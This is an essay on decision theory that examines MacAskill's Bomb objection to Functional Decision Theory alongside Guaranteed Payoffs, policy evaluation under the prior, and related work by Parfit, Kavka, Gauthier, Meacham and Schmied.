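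These cases show that keeping Guaranteed Payoffs has drawbacks, but giving it up doesn't commit anyone to taking the bomb. *A Trilemma Regarding Newcomblike Problems* mentions the philosopher David Gauthier, who holds that an agent may abandon a commitment if following it would leave her worse off than if she had never made it. Such an agent would take one box when both are transparent, because she still leaves with a million, but she would pay the $100 in the bomb case. Gauthier's view therefore violates Guaranteed Payoffs but still gives the answer MacAskill wants there.

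### Is anyone ever certain?

Guaranteed Payoffs applies only under certainty, and a careful reasoner might never be certain of an empirical fact such as the presence of a bomb. MacAskill anticipates this objection and gives two replies. First, an agent gives probability 1 to any proposition that is part of her evidence, so whether she can be certain depends on what counts as evidence. Second, even if she can't be certain, similar principles would apply when she is nearly certain.

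The second reply is enough. Suppose that after looking, she assigns probability q to there being a bomb in Left. Taking Left has an expected cost of q × V, and taking Right costs $100, so Right is better if q is above $100/V. If V is $10 billion, she should pay even if she thinks there is only a 1-in-50-million chance of a bomb. A small doubt about what she sees therefore doesn't weaken the critics' argument, but it doesn't make the argument more persuasive to a defender of FDT either, because q is still her probability after updating on what she sees.

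Demski raises a different difficulty. An agent who was certain of everything would also be certain of what she was about to do, and it isn't clear how she could then compare her options. MacAskill's wording mostly avoids this problem because it requires certainty only about the state of nature and the payoff of each act. The agent can know what would happen if she took each box without knowing which one she will take.

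These two kinds of knowledge are harder to separate here because a note from a nearly infallible predictor is very strong evidence about what she will do. If the predictor were infallible, anyone evaluating Left would have to reason about an impossible act. MacAskill's predictor has a tiny error rate, so both acts remain possible and Demski's difficulty doesn't defeat the principle.

Demski himself sets it aside, and says that a version of FDT would accept the principle if "certainty" meant certainty under the agent's prior. An agent who was sure from the start that there would be a bomb in Left, whatever her disposition, would take Right under FDT. In MacAskill's case, she becomes certain only when she looks.

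### Is the principle neutral ground?

Both CDT and EDT satisfy Guaranteed Payoffs, so a committed one-boxer can accept it. One commenter therefore overstated the case in complaining that the principle does little more than judge FDT by the standards of CDT.

It isn't neutral between those theories and updateless ones. Demski makes this clear by asking how to set out the bomb case in the framework of the statistician Leonard Savage, in which each act leads to an outcome in each of several states that the agent can't control. One way is to start after she has seen the bomb. There is then one state, she can burn or pay $100, and the predictor has dropped out of the problem. The other way is to start before the forecast and treat her policies as the options:

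| Policy on seeing a bomb | Forecast correct (probability 1 − 10⁻²⁴) | Forecast wrong (probability 10⁻²⁴) |
|---|---|---|
| Take Left | $0 | −V |
| Take Right | −$100 | $0 |

Neither policy is better in both columns, and taking Left has the higher expected payoff unless V is astronomically large. Savage's framework can't determine which description the agent should use. Guaranteed Payoffs assumes the description that starts after she has seen the bomb, while FDT assumes the one that starts before the forecast.

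Thoma finds a similar stalemate in the debate about Frieda. Frieda should take the certain million if rationality means doing well by one's preferences among the options still open, but she should take the gamble if it means doing so among the options available at the start. Thoma calls these standards "open prospects" and "initial prospects", and argues that neither can justify both doing what seems best now and sticking to the plan that seemed best at the start. However, she finds initial prospects intuitively implausible, and many readers of the bomb case would agree.

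MacAskill can't use Guaranteed Payoffs as a premise that defenders of FDT are already committed to. Anyone who ranks policies by their expected utility under the prior will violate it when the predictor is reliable enough, and people who take only one box in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem had rejected it before considering the Bomb case.

MacAskill's principle might still be true, but its plausibility in everyday life is equally good evidence for FDT's narrower version. In everyday life, hardly anyone's situation depends on an accurate forecast of how she would respond to it. Without such a forecast, an FDT agent who is certain of what each act will bring also takes the best outcome. The two versions give different advice only in cases like the bomb, and there MacAskill's principle is no more secure than the judgment that the agent should pay the $100.

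## The defence that judges policies before the prediction

Defenders of FDT ask which policy for responding to a bomb would have been best before the predictor made its forecast. They think the agent should follow that policy even after she sees the bomb, which means taking Left. This test uses only ordinary probabilities, so it doesn't depend on FDT's unfinished account of counterfactuals.

### The game tree

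MacAskill leaves some doubt about what the predictor was trying to forecast. In *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, Schmied removes the doubt by making the forecast about which box the agent would take on seeing a bomb in Left. The case then has three stages:

1. The predictor forecasts which box the agent would take if she saw a bomb in Left. The forecast is wrong with probability e, which is 10⁻²⁴ in MacAskill's case.
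2. If the forecast is Right, the predictor puts a bomb in Left. If the forecast is Left, the predictor leaves the box empty.
3. The agent looks in Left and chooses. If there is a bomb, taking Left costs her V, the value of avoiding this death, and taking Right costs her the fee F, which is $100. If there is no bomb, Left is free and Right still costs F.

The case can be drawn as a tree that splits into a branch with a bomb and a branch without one, and each branch splits again when the agent chooses. There are four possible outcomes: she burns, she pays $100 to avoid a bomb, she takes an empty box for free, or she pays $100 for nothing. MacAskill's story starts at the third stage, on the branch with the bomb.

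Because the predictor can make mistakes, she might find herself on either branch, whatever she is disposed to do. A policy therefore needs one act for each branch, and there are four policies:

| On seeing a bomb | On seeing no bomb | Payoff if forecast correct | Payoff if forecast wrong | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | $0 | −V | −eV |
| Right | Left | −F | $0 | −(1 − e)F |
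| Left | Right | −F | −V | −(1 − e)F − eV |
| Right | Right | −F | −F | −F |

An agent who follows either of the last two policies pays for Right even when Left is empty. She would do better to take Left when it is empty and keep the same response to a bomb. That leaves the first two policies, which differ only in what she does if she sees a bomb.

Suppose V is $10 million. Her expected loss is then 10⁻¹⁷ dollars if she is disposed to take Left on seeing a bomb, and almost exactly $100 if she is disposed to take Right. The Left policy would still have the higher expected payoff if the predictor were wrong once in a million forecasts.

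Suppose an agent had faced this problem once a second since the Big Bang and had always been disposed to take Left. The chance that she would have seen even one bomb is less than one in two million. An agent disposed to take Right would have seen a bomb almost every time and paid $100 each time.

### Why not take Left only when it is empty?

Many people who hear about the case propose a compromise in which the agent looks in the open boxes first, takes Left if it holds no bomb, and otherwise pays to take Right. This seems to let the agent take the free box without any risk.

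CDT and EDT agents follow the compromise policy in the second row of the table. The predictor forecasts how the agent would respond to a bomb. An agent with this policy would take Right, so the predictor puts a bomb in Left and she pays $100. She would take Left if it were empty, but it almost never is, so this almost never saves her the $100.

If an agent follows the compromise policy, the predictor has made no mistake, because it predicted that she would take Right and she does. Yet people who propose the compromise sometimes describe the bomb as the predictor's mistake, which a sensible agent would work around.

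The compromise looks better if the predictor is only forecasting which box she will end up taking. Either forecast would then come true, since she takes Left if the predictor forecasts Left and leaves that box empty, and Right if the predictor forecasts Right and puts a bomb in Left. A kind predictor could save her the fee and a malicious one could make her pay it, both without ever being wrong, so the description of the case would no longer settle what happens to her. An agent with the policy in the third row would cause the opposite problem, since she would falsify any forecast about which box she ends up taking. Schmied's version avoids both problems because the forecast is about how she would respond to one specified observation.

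The compromise does ensure that someone who follows it will never burn, even if the predictor breaks the rules and puts a bomb in Left regardless of the forecast. If the predictor keeps to the rules, however, she pays $100 to avoid a 10⁻²⁴ chance of death. Anyone who drives across town to save $100 accepts a much greater risk. No policy lets her both keep the $100 and refuse a box with a visible bomb, so a critic who wants her to take Right must accept that she will nearly always pay.

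### Success by the prior

Demski defines a decision theory's success by this calculation. In the comments under *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, he says his claim that UDT gets the most utility means that it has the highest expected utility by its own prior. In the bomb case, MacAskill sets the probabilities by stating the predictor's failure rate. Taking Left is the best choice by those probabilities, so Demski doesn't find it bizarre.

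MacAskill finds it striking that Yudkowsky and Soares never mention this standard in their paper. Demski explains that they focused on harder examples, in which the agent is also uncertain about logic and mathematics, and expected utility by the prior is hard to define. He thinks UDT illustrates the basic idea more clearly, and he takes the claim that FDT "does better" to mean that FDT picks the acts UDT would pick.

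He also accepts that UDT in a sense changes the problem by starting before the agent has seen the bomb. He thinks this is legitimate because the case description mentions a failure rate, which implies that other outcomes were possible.

By this standard, an agent who complains about the bomb is like a gambler who accepted odds of a trillion trillion to one in her favour, lost, and now says the bet doesn't look so rational. Demski thinks her complaint is irrelevant, because she should still bet according to the odds. Vaniver compares the case to a plane crash. It would be unfair to call the passengers morons for boarding, since they had to decide before they knew the plane would crash. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* repeats this comparison in its reply to MacAskill.

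In the bomb case, the agent gets the bad news while she can still save herself for $100. Both comparisons leave out this feature, which matters to critics. The gambler has already placed her bet, and the passengers are already in the air, when they get the bad news. The agent is more like a passenger who learns at the gate that the plane is going to crash, and who boards because planes are usually safe.

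Defenders have an answer to this version too. The agent's willingness to take a box with a bomb in it is the reason she would almost certainly have found the box empty, whereas a passenger's willingness to board doomed planes doesn't make planes safer. If the agent were someone who turned back at the last moment, the predictor would have foreseen that and planted the bomb. The comparisons with gambling and flying show that one terrible result doesn't discredit a good policy. To conclude that she should take the box with the bomb, defenders also need the claim that she should carry out the policy even when she can see the result in advance.

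### How an agent comes to face the bomb

Demski supports his standard with the rule that anyone who invents a decision problem should have in mind a definite procedure that would reliably put agents into the situation it describes. He calls this procedure the "construction" and judges agents by how well they do when someone runs it on them.

In the bomb case, the construction is the three-stage tree. It puts nearly all agents who would take Right in front of a bomb, but agents who would take Left face one only about once in every 10²⁴ attempts. An FDT agent would take Left, so an experimenter who wanted to watch such an agent face a bomb would have to wait for a prediction error or cheat by planting the bomb regardless of the prediction.

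Demski argues that the agent's disposition to take Left makes the situation rare, not that the situation is too rare to matter. Bentham's Bulldog correctly rejects the second argument, because a theory of rational choice should give the right advice even in situations that hardly ever occur. Demski's argument would not support a theory that gave foolish advice about a freak accident without making the accident less likely.

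If the predictor were infallible, nobody could put a Left-taker in front of a bomb, so the construction would fail. Demski thinks this can be a good thing, because following the theory then makes a bad situation impossible. He refers to an exchange with Soares that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published as *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017). MacAskill's predictor can make mistakes, so here a decision can only make the bad outcome unlikely.

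In the exchange that MIRI published, Soares's correspondent agrees that such problems need a fuller specification, and guesses that game theorists would then get the right answer with their usual methods. They suggest that FDT may be a way of clarifying ambiguous games. On this view, people fail to formalise problems that involve highly accurate predictors, but their decision theories aren't wrong.

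This suggestion can explain why two people who both maximise expected utility might disagree about the bomb. It doesn't explain the whole disagreement, because a critic can accept every detail of the tree and still ask what the agent should do at the third stage. She can know how she came to face a bomb and still not know whether to consider the cases in which she would not have faced one.

### The best strategy and the best move

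The tree is an extensive-form game, a standard way in game theory to represent a game as a tree of successive moves. Such a game can have just one player, with chance events in place of opponents. *Single player extensive-form games as a model of UDT* (cousin_it, 2014) uses these one-player games as a simplified version of UDT. Demski uses the same model to show exactly where UDT differs from CDT.

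A strategy is optimal if no other strategy has a higher expected payoff in the whole game. A subgame is the part of a game that remains after some point in the tree. Game theorists often require a strategy to be optimal in every subgame as well, including subgames that the strategy makes very unlikely. According to Demski, UDT requires only that a strategy be optimal in the whole game, while CDT in effect also requires it to be optimal in every subgame.

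In the bomb case, no strategy meets both requirements. The best strategy for the whole game has her take Left on seeing a bomb. But in the part of the game that begins after she sees the bomb, Right is the best move, because it costs her $100 while Left loses her V.

This conflict doesn't arise in ordinary games with one player who remembers her earlier moves. If her strategy included a poor move in a subgame she might reach, she could raise her expected payoff by replacing just that move. As with Frieda's lottery, this relies on her chance of reaching the subgame not depending on what she would do there. In the bomb case, however, replacing Left with Right raises her chance of facing a bomb from 10⁻²⁴ to nearly 1.

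The requirement about subgames is useful in games with several players because it rules out empty threats. Suppose a firm threatens to start a ruinous price war if a competitor enters its market. The competitor can ignore the threat if the firm would lose money by carrying it out. Opponents normally have to guess what a player will do from what will be in her interest when the time comes, but some predictors can examine her disposition directly. If she would carry out a threat even against her own interest, such a predictor will know, and the threat will work. Defenders of FDT can therefore say that the usual reason for the requirement does not apply when the other party is a reliable predictor.

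By the textbook definition, a subgame can't separate two points in the game tree at which a player has the same information. If the simulation's response to a bomb counts as a move by the agent, made with the same information as her real one, then her real choice doesn't begin a proper subgame and the usual requirement doesn't apply to it. The requirement does apply if the simulation is just one of the predictor's instruments.

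Demski acknowledges that the model leaves out games with several players and uncertainty about logic, but he considers it sufficient for much of what MacAskill discusses.

### The bomb as ransomware

The predictor may also have a game-theoretic motive. In July 2026, the decision theorist who had volunteered as an academic supporter of FDT retold the bomb case as a ransomware attack.

An extortionist can encrypt a company's data. The company can then pay $100 to recover the data, or refuse and bear a large loss. Refusal also hurts the extortionist, who has wasted a hack and may attract bad publicity and police attention. So the extortionist forecasts the company's response before acting. If the extortionist expects the company to pay, they encrypt the data and leave a note. Otherwise, they do nothing.

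Encrypting the data corresponds to planting the bomb, paying corresponds to taking Right, and refusing corresponds to taking Left. The only new element is the cost to the extortionist, which gives the extortionist a reason to leave refusers alone. MacAskill's predictor follows the same rule without any stated reason.

A company that follows CDT would pay, so the extortionist attacks it. A company that follows FDT would refuse, so the extortionist leaves it alone unless the forecast is wrong, which happens about once in a trillion trillion forecasts. When it does, the company still refuses and loses its data. In this retelling, the refusal is part of a policy that protects the company the rest of the time, even though it looks senseless in isolation. Players in many games have to accept a loss in one branch to do better in the others, and the agent who burns is in the losing branch of the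 same kind of policy.

Macé, in a forum comment, describes problems with a perfect predictor as games in which a leader moves and a follower observes the move and makes the best reply. Game theorists call these Stackelberg games. The agent is the leader even though the predictor acts first, because an accurate forecast has the same effect as seeing the agent's move. A leader gains from moving first only if she can't take the move back after the follower has replied, so an agent who reconsiders when she sees the bomb gives up this advantage.

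One comment under *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* makes the same point about ordinary blackmail, arguing that to avoid threats, a person has to be someone who really would defy a blackmailer and suffer the exposure.

The ransomware version makes taking Left easier to understand, but partly by bringing back considerations that MacAskill had excluded. A company may refuse to pay because the money would fund further attacks, because it wants a reputation for refusing, or because it resents being exploited. The agent in the bomb case has none of these reasons, since her predictor is dead and she is alone in the universe. Without them, the company's decision depends on the same two expected payoffs as hers. Someone who rejects that calculation can say the company should also pay once it has lost access to its data, just as Schwarz says his blackmail victim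 should pay $1.

The ransomware version concedes that the word "rational" doesn't settle the matter, since critics judge the branch while defenders judge the policy. On this account, the bomb case is another instance of a long disagreement among game theorists about whether players should honour a commitment that no longer benefits them.

### Hummus and avocado

MacAskill objects to the prior-based standard with an example that doesn't involve predictors. Suppose someone is choosing between an avocado sandwich and a hummus sandwich. Her prior was that she prefers avocado, but she has since tasted both and found that she prefers hummus. The avocado sandwich has the higher expected utility by her prior, but she should obviously choose the hummus. MacAskill concludes that the standard is not compelling, and that FDT, as he understood it from the paper, would wrongly recommend the avocado.

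Demski replies that the standard applies to a choice made in response to what she has learned. Suppose that before tasting anything, she thought there was a 70% chance that she would prefer avocado. Give the sandwich she prefers a value of 1 and the other a value of 0. The expected values by her prior are:

- Always choose avocado: 0.7
- Always choose hummus: 0.3
- Taste both and choose the one she prefers: 1

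The last policy is the best by her prior, and it tells her to choose hummus now that she has found she likes it. She can reach the same answer without comparing whole policies, by considering only the 30% chance that she would turn out to prefer hummus. By her prior, choosing hummus in that event adds 0.3 to her expected value, while choosing avocado adds nothing.

So an agent who judges by the prior can still learn from experience. In the sandwich case, she does exactly what an ordinary agent who updated her beliefs would do. Demski says that the two approaches come apart in the bomb case and in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. The reason is visible in the general formula for the expected payoff of a policy π:

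Expected payoff of π = the sum, over every possible observation o, of P(o | π) × u(π(o), o)

Here P(o | π) is the probability of making observation o if she has policy π, and u(π(o), o) is the payoff from doing what π prescribes after that observation. With the sandwiches, P(o | π) is the same for every policy, because what she would order has no effect on what she turns out to like. So she can maximise each term of the sum separately by choosing the best act for each observation.

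In the bomb case, P(o | π) depends on the policy. If π has her take Left on seeing a bomb, the bomb contributes e × (−V) to the sum. If π has her take Right, it contributes (1 − e) × (−F). Right has the better payoff once there is a bomb, but a policy of taking Right makes a bomb almost certain.

MacAskill's example therefore works only against an agent who ignores what she has learned, and Demski's agent doesn't do that. Both sides choose the hummus, but they disagree about whether P(o | π) should still matter to an agent who has already observed o.

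### Can she still take the earlier point of view?

Critics think that comparing policies from before the prediction should not decide what the agent does now. She could have compared four policies before the forecast, but now she has only two acts to choose from, and neither can put her back in the earlier position. An empty Left box "isn't on the table", to use Schwarz's phrase about blackmail. MacAskill likewise sees little reason to judge a choice by how well the agent does in possible worlds that she isn't in.

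Schwarz adds that FDT sometimes evaluates an act by considering only scenarios in which nobody performs it. Refusing blackmail, for example, gets its value from cases in which there is no threat to refuse. Likewise, the policy of taking Left on seeing a bomb gets all of its advantage from cases in which there is no bomb. Defenders accept this description but don't think it makes the policy worthless, since a deterrent's benefits also come from the occasions when nobody has to carry it out.

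In a comment under *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory*, one defender suggests that the disagreement arises because most readers take it as given that the described situation is really happening. UDT does not assume this. A policy also covers situations that never occur, and a predictor can examine how the agent would respond to them. The agent's choice of policy helps determine which situations are real. Another commenter objects that if something is happening to an agent, it is real by definition.

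The suggestion works best when the predictor is infallible, since a Left-taker would then never really see a bomb. MacAskill's predictor occasionally errs, so a Left-taker can really see one. MacAskill asks what she should do then, and the defence has to apply to her too.

In Schmied's *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, the agent has a different reason to take the earlier point of view, which is loyalty to her past self. Having just seen the bomb, she asks what her past self would have committed to. She compares a few hours of cleaning up glitter with a 10⁻²⁴ chance of burning to death, and realises that she would have accepted the tiny risk. Terrified, she reaches for the safe box, but she can't bring herself to take it because that would be a betrayal. She decides that she has simply been unlucky and takes the bomb.

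This version doesn't require the agent to believe that she can change the past, or that taking the bomb is rational by the usual standards. Schmied treats loyalty as separate from decision theory, and describes the study of such commitments as the study of how people should force their future selves to be irrational. The defence does require an earlier commitment, and Schmied recommends that everyone commit now to doing whatever it would have been good to have committed to in advance. MacAskill doesn't say whether the agent in his case made such a commitment. If she didn't, taking Right wouldn't betray anyone, so loyalty gives her no reason to take Left.

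## The view that the disposition is rational and the act is not

Several critics of FDT accept that, before the forecast, the agent would do well to be someone who takes Left on seeing a bomb, but they deny that this makes it rational for her to take Left once the bomb is there. Derek Parfit, who devised the hitchhiker problem, called this combination "rational irrationality". In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001), he says that a disposition could be in someone's interests and rational for her to acquire, but irrational for her to act on.

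Parfit's main example is Schelling's Case, in which a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The robber might kill the whole family even if the man gives in, so the man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane. Threats no longer work on him, and he can't call the police, so the family is safer. Until the drug wears off, he beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them.

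Parfit thinks it was rational to take the drug and irrational to burn the manuscripts. He adds that the robber saw the man take the drug and knows what it does, so the crazy behaviour isn't needed to convince the robber and achieves nothing.

Critics of FDT can describe the bomb case in the same way. Being disposed to take Left very probably saves the agent $100, and taking a box with a bomb in it is a bad side effect of that good disposition. But unlike the drugged man, the agent looking at the bomb can still reason, so it is less obvious that she could have the disposition while believing that acting on it would be irrational.

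### A million dollars for an intention

In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) shows why this is difficult. A billionaire offers someone a vial of toxin that would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay her a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A reliable brain scanner will check her intention. She doesn't have to drink the toxin to get the money, and she can change her mind after she is paid.

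She would happily be ill for a day to earn a million dollars. But by tomorrow afternoon she will either have the money or not, and drinking the toxin will only make her ill. She can foresee this tonight. If she plans to form the intention and drop it after midnight, she doesn't really intend to drink. She could give herself a reason to drink by hiring a hitman to kill her if she doesn't, but the contract forbids such arrangements, along with hypnosis and deliberate forgetting.

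Kavka concludes that intentions are only partly under our control. He regards them as dispositions to act, based on reasons for acting. The woman has a strong reason to intend to drink but no reason to drink, so she finds it very hard to form the intention. He compares this to belief, since nobody can believe something just because they are offered money to do so.

In the bomb case, the agent wouldn't benefit from changing her mind later, even if she could. The scanner in Kavka's toxin puzzle detects what someone intends at midnight, but the predictor in the bomb case forecasts what the agent will do when she sees the bomb. To get the benefit of the disposition, she has to be someone who really would take Left.

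Her intention may still be easier to form than the toxin drinker's, because it is conditional. She intends to take Left if she ever sees a bomb, and she can be almost certain that she never will. But the low probability of seeing a bomb doesn't give her a reason to take Left if she does see one. In an earlier article on nuclear deterrence, Kavka found a similar conflict between reasons for forming a conditional intention and reasons for acting on it.

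Parfit accepts that believing an act is irrational may make it harder to become disposed to do it. But he thinks it is sometimes possible, since the man in Schelling's Case does it by taking a drug. So rational irrationality is coherent, but a person can't get its full benefit just by understanding it. If she agrees with MacAskill about the act and will still be able to follow his advice when she sees the bomb, she doesn't have the disposition that would have saved her $100.

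### Judging acts and characters separately

MacAskill develops the position into a general theory in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. He points out that we can evaluate many things besides acts, such as characters, motives, dispositions and rules. He calls anything we might evaluate an "evaluative focal point", and defines global expected utility theory as follows:

- For any evaluative focal point x, the right x is the one that maximises expected utility.

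The theory assesses each focal point directly, by its own expected utility. Some forms of rule-consequentialism instead assess rules by their consequences but acts only by whether they conform to the best rules, so the right act may have worse consequences than another available act. MacAskill suspects that FDT also judges acts indirectly, according to the best decision procedure. Because CDT and EDT judge acts directly, he thinks it odd to present the three theories as rivals.

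MacAskill favours a causal version, Global CDT. He illustrates it with the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Global CDT can imply that defecting is the right act but that the right sort of person to be is a cooperator, for instance because other people can tell what she is like and treat her accordingly. MacAskill says similar things hold for blackmail. He dislikes the phrase "rational irrationality" because it suggests that one thing is both rational and irrational, when the two words apply to different things.

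Demski replies in the comments that FDT fits into this scheme, because one possible focal point is an algorithm's output for given inputs. Demski argues that both Global CDT and a global version of EDT would rate "Left" as the best output for the inputs of the bomb case, at least if changing the output also changes the predictor's simulation. MacAskill can accept this and still say that taking Left is the wrong act. But the agent has to do one thing or the other, and separate evaluations of the output and the act don't settle which evaluation she should follow.

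Global CDT's verdict on dispositions also depends on whether the forecast has been made. Before the forecast, a lasting disposition to take Left is good to have because it will cause the predictor to leave the box empty. After the forecast, it can do no more good and might kill her, so she should get rid of it if she can. But if she could get rid of it on seeing the bomb, the predictor would probably have foreseen that. The best disposition to have at the start is therefore one that she can't get rid of later, even though she will then have reason to.

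### Changing what the agent wants

Schwarz also suggests getting the benefits of FDT by changing what the agent cares about instead of her decision rule. A blackmail victim with a strong sense of pride might prefer ruin to giving in. Refusing would then be the best act under CDT, and a blackmailer who knew this would leave her alone. Two people who care about each other's prison sentences as much as their own will cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma without any special theory of choice.

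Schwarz offers this partly as an answer to the argument that natural selection would favour people who reason as FDT recommends, since situations resembling blackmail and the prisoner's dilemma have probably been common in human history. He replies that natural selection could have produced much of the same behaviour by giving people pride, a taste for revenge and concern for others. If he wanted to design a successful agent for a world like ours, he would build a CDT agent who cares what happens to other people.

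This works less well for the bomb. No ordinary emotion would make someone prefer burning to death over paying $100 to a predictor who is dead and never wanted anything from her. Under CDT, taking Left would be rational for an agent who cared more about never paying than about staying alive, but she wouldn't have the preferences that make the case puzzling. Schwarz doesn't claim that his proposal covers every case. His CDT agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, which he thinks matters little because such situations practically never arise. He allows that purely selfish agents might do better over their lifetimes by following FDT, but he doesn't think this makes FDT's recommendations correct.

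### When a good plan justifies the act

Some philosophers deny that a disposition can be rational when the act it produces is not. David Gauthier held that a disposition is rational if the agent can expect to do best by having it, and that an act is rational if it comes from such a disposition. He wanted to show that self-interested people have reason to keep their promises. If other people can partly tell whether we are trustworthy, they will exclude us from useful agreements unless we really are, so being trustworthy is in our interest. Gauthier inferred that it is rational to keep a promise even when breaking it would benefit us more.

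Parfit's objection also involves a bomb. Two people live on a desert island, and neither can hide her dispositions from the other. The first tries to enslave the second by regularly threatening to explode a bomb. The second can stay free only by becoming someone who ignores threats, and she succeeds. Then, in a momentary lapse, the first threatens to blow them both up unless she gets a coconut. On Gauthier's original view, it is rational for the second to keep the coconut and die.

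Gauthier at first accepted this conclusion but later revised his view. Parfit distinguishes the original view, the revision, and a further revision that he thinks Gauthier might need. These three views have different implications in the bomb case and in the case of the woman who cuts off her leg thirty years after waking, if each agent deliberately acquired her disposition before the prediction.

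| It is rational to act on a disposition if the agent has reason to believe that... | Bomb case | Leg case |
|---|---|---|
| acquiring it would make her life go better (judged when she acquired it) | Take Left | Cut off the leg |
| acquiring it did make her life go better | Take Right | Cut off the leg |
| having it now is making her life go better | Take Right | Keep the leg |

On the second version, the agent must consider how her disposition has turned out for her. An agent who sees the bomb knows that her disposition has turned out badly, since without it she would almost certainly have paid $100 and survived, so she may abandon it. The woman in the leg case has had thirty good years that she would probably have missed without her disposition, so on this version she should still use the knife.

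Parfit finds this hard to accept. He changes the island example so that ignoring threats once saved the second islander's life. Under the second version, she should then keep the coconut and die, because the disposition has done her more good than harm overall. He asks why she should die now merely because the disposition used to be useful, especially if a rescue party has just landed on the beach.

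The third version avoids these results, but Gauthier would lose much of his defence of promises. Trustworthiness helps people when they negotiate agreements, but it may no longer help them when they have to keep their word. It would then be rational for them to break any promise they could break secretly and quickly.

Gauthier also argued, against the philosopher David Lewis, that anyone who accepts a policy of deterrence can't consistently reject the acts it requires. Parfit replies that the policy requires only the intention or the disposition, and that the acts are unwelcome side effects. In the bomb case, his reply implies that the agent's disposition keeps the box empty and that taking Left does nothing to keep it empty. An FDT agent wouldn't accept this description. She regards her choice and the simulation's as the same output of the same function, so she can't imagine the simulation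 taking Left while she takes Right. Whether rational irrationality is a good account of the bomb case depends largely on whether she is right.

McClennen's theory of resolute choice uses plans instead of dispositions. He contrasted a sophisticated chooser, who predicts what she will prefer later and rules out any plan she would abandon, with a resolute chooser, who adopts the plan that looks best at the start and carries it out because she adopted it. In Bomb, before the forecast, the sophisticated chooser foresees that she would refuse to burn, so she expects to pay $100. The resolute chooser plans to take Left and sticks to that plan.

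Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* surveys attempts to show that a rational person can be resolute. Some defend not reconsidering a settled plan. Others first evaluate procedures for deliberating, then argue that it is rational to act on a beneficial procedure even against one's current preferences. In the bomb case, the agent planned for seeing a bomb, so she hasn't learned anything her plan left out, even though seeing one looks like an excellent reason to reconsider. Parfit's objection applies again to the argument from procedures, because a beneficial procedure can still produce an act that does no good.

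Christopher Meacham's cohesive decision theory is closer still to FDT. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) presents it in a discussion of agents who can irrevocably commit themselves to a course of action. Meacham calls a function that assigns an act to every decision problem a comprehensive strategy. Roughly, an agent following the cohesive theory acts on the comprehensive strategy she would have bound herself to at the outset, whether or not she had the chance. Schmied considers the theory FDT's closest academic relative and thinks that it gives essentially the same recommendations, apart from differences over counterfactuals. The cohesive theory therefore also classes burning to death in the bomb case as rational.

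### One commitment to cover every case

In July 2026, Schmied proposed keeping FDT's behaviour but giving up the claim that it is rational. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment theory* starts from ordinary blackmail, where everyone agrees that a person should, if she can, bind herself in advance not to pay. There are many such situations and nobody can list them all beforehand, so Schmied suggests a single "great commitment" to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. He calls this commitment tautologically good and leaves the details to a new field called commitment theory.

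On this account, decision theory and commitment theory deal with separate questions. The first is how to work out what would follow from an option, which is where CDT and EDT disagree. The second is how far an agent should keep to what her past self would have chosen before she learned what she now knows. Schmied thinks much of what people call FDT belongs to commitment theory.

In Schmied's bomb story, the agent keeps this commitment, burning out of loyalty to her past self. She briefly wonders whether burning is worse than any amount of cleaning up glitter, but admits she doesn't believe it is. Schmied compares the psychology to telling yourself at night to get up early, and says it is an empirical question whether anyone could keep such a commitment even if it meant dying.

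Several readers doubted that they could take Left. One commenter on Schmied's blog would pay a few hundred dollars for the sake of a past self but would not burn to death, even though this policy would probably mean cleaning up some glitter. Another reader, commenting on the LessWrong version of the post, suggested a different ending, in which the agent begins to suspect that the predictor made no mistake and knew her commitment was weaker than she thought. She takes Right and spends a week picking glitter out of the carpet. A correct prediction is by far the more likely explanation of what she sees, unless she has some independent way of knowing that she would take Left.

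Loyalty gives the agent a reason to follow through that Kavka's toxin drinker lacked. Kavka notes that promising yourself to drink the toxin could help if you took pride in never releasing yourself from such promises, but he considers such people strange. *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle* argues more generally that intending to do something is not making yourself a promise that you are obliged to keep. If the agent simply cares about loyalty more than her life, commitment theory becomes a version of Schwarz's proposal to change what she wants. Schmied instead describes commitment as deliberately ignoring one's preferences, but this leaves it unclear what reason the agent has to keep ignoring them.

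Another problem is that the commitment is vague. When a reader worried about accidentally committing to something crazy, Schmied answered that you could later decide you hadn't meant anything like that. But an agent could decide the same thing on seeing the bomb. A good predictor would know that, so the commitment wouldn't save her from having to clean up the glitter.

Schmied doesn't regard commitment theory as the whole truth. In *Decision theory and metaphysics*, an introduction to a series of posts, he presents it as an uncontroversial place to start and says he accepts the metaphysical claims he thinks FDT needs. Wei Dai, who introduced UDT, objected to giving up the word "rational" even temporarily. Dai would prefer an account on which people should always do what is rational, and thinks it is too early to concede that no such account exists. Schmied replied that rationality might have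 two parts, one concerned with decisions and the other with commitments.

### An agent who never committed herself

Suppose the agent has never thought about predictors or made a plan before she sees the bomb. For MacAskill and Parfit, she should still pay to take Right. Gauthier's theory gives her no reason to take Left either, because she has no beneficial disposition to act on. Nor does McClennen's, because his resolute chooser carries out a plan she has adopted, and this agent has none. Only theories that appeal to a hypothetical commitment, such as FDT and Meacham's cohesive theory, still require her to take Left and burn.

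Dai found this case difficult. In the discussion under *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, a commenter observed that even a selfish person would want to bind herself to Left before opening her eyes. Dai answered that if she hadn't done so, she could say it was now rational to choose Right. Dai didn't know how to reply to her without showing that something was wrong with her selfish values. Defenders of FDT can reply that a theory of choice should apply to everyone, including people who haven't heard of it, but then they can't appeal to promise-keeping or loyalty to support it.

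A commitment can also come too late. The predictor in MacAskill's case is long dead, and the agent may have committed herself only after the forecast. A CDT agent would bind herself to take Left only if the forecast was still to come, since a commitment can't affect a past forecast. Yudkowsky made this objection in a comment on Schmied's blog, saying that a CDT agent who makes a grand commitment ends up with Son-of-CDT, which differs from FDT.

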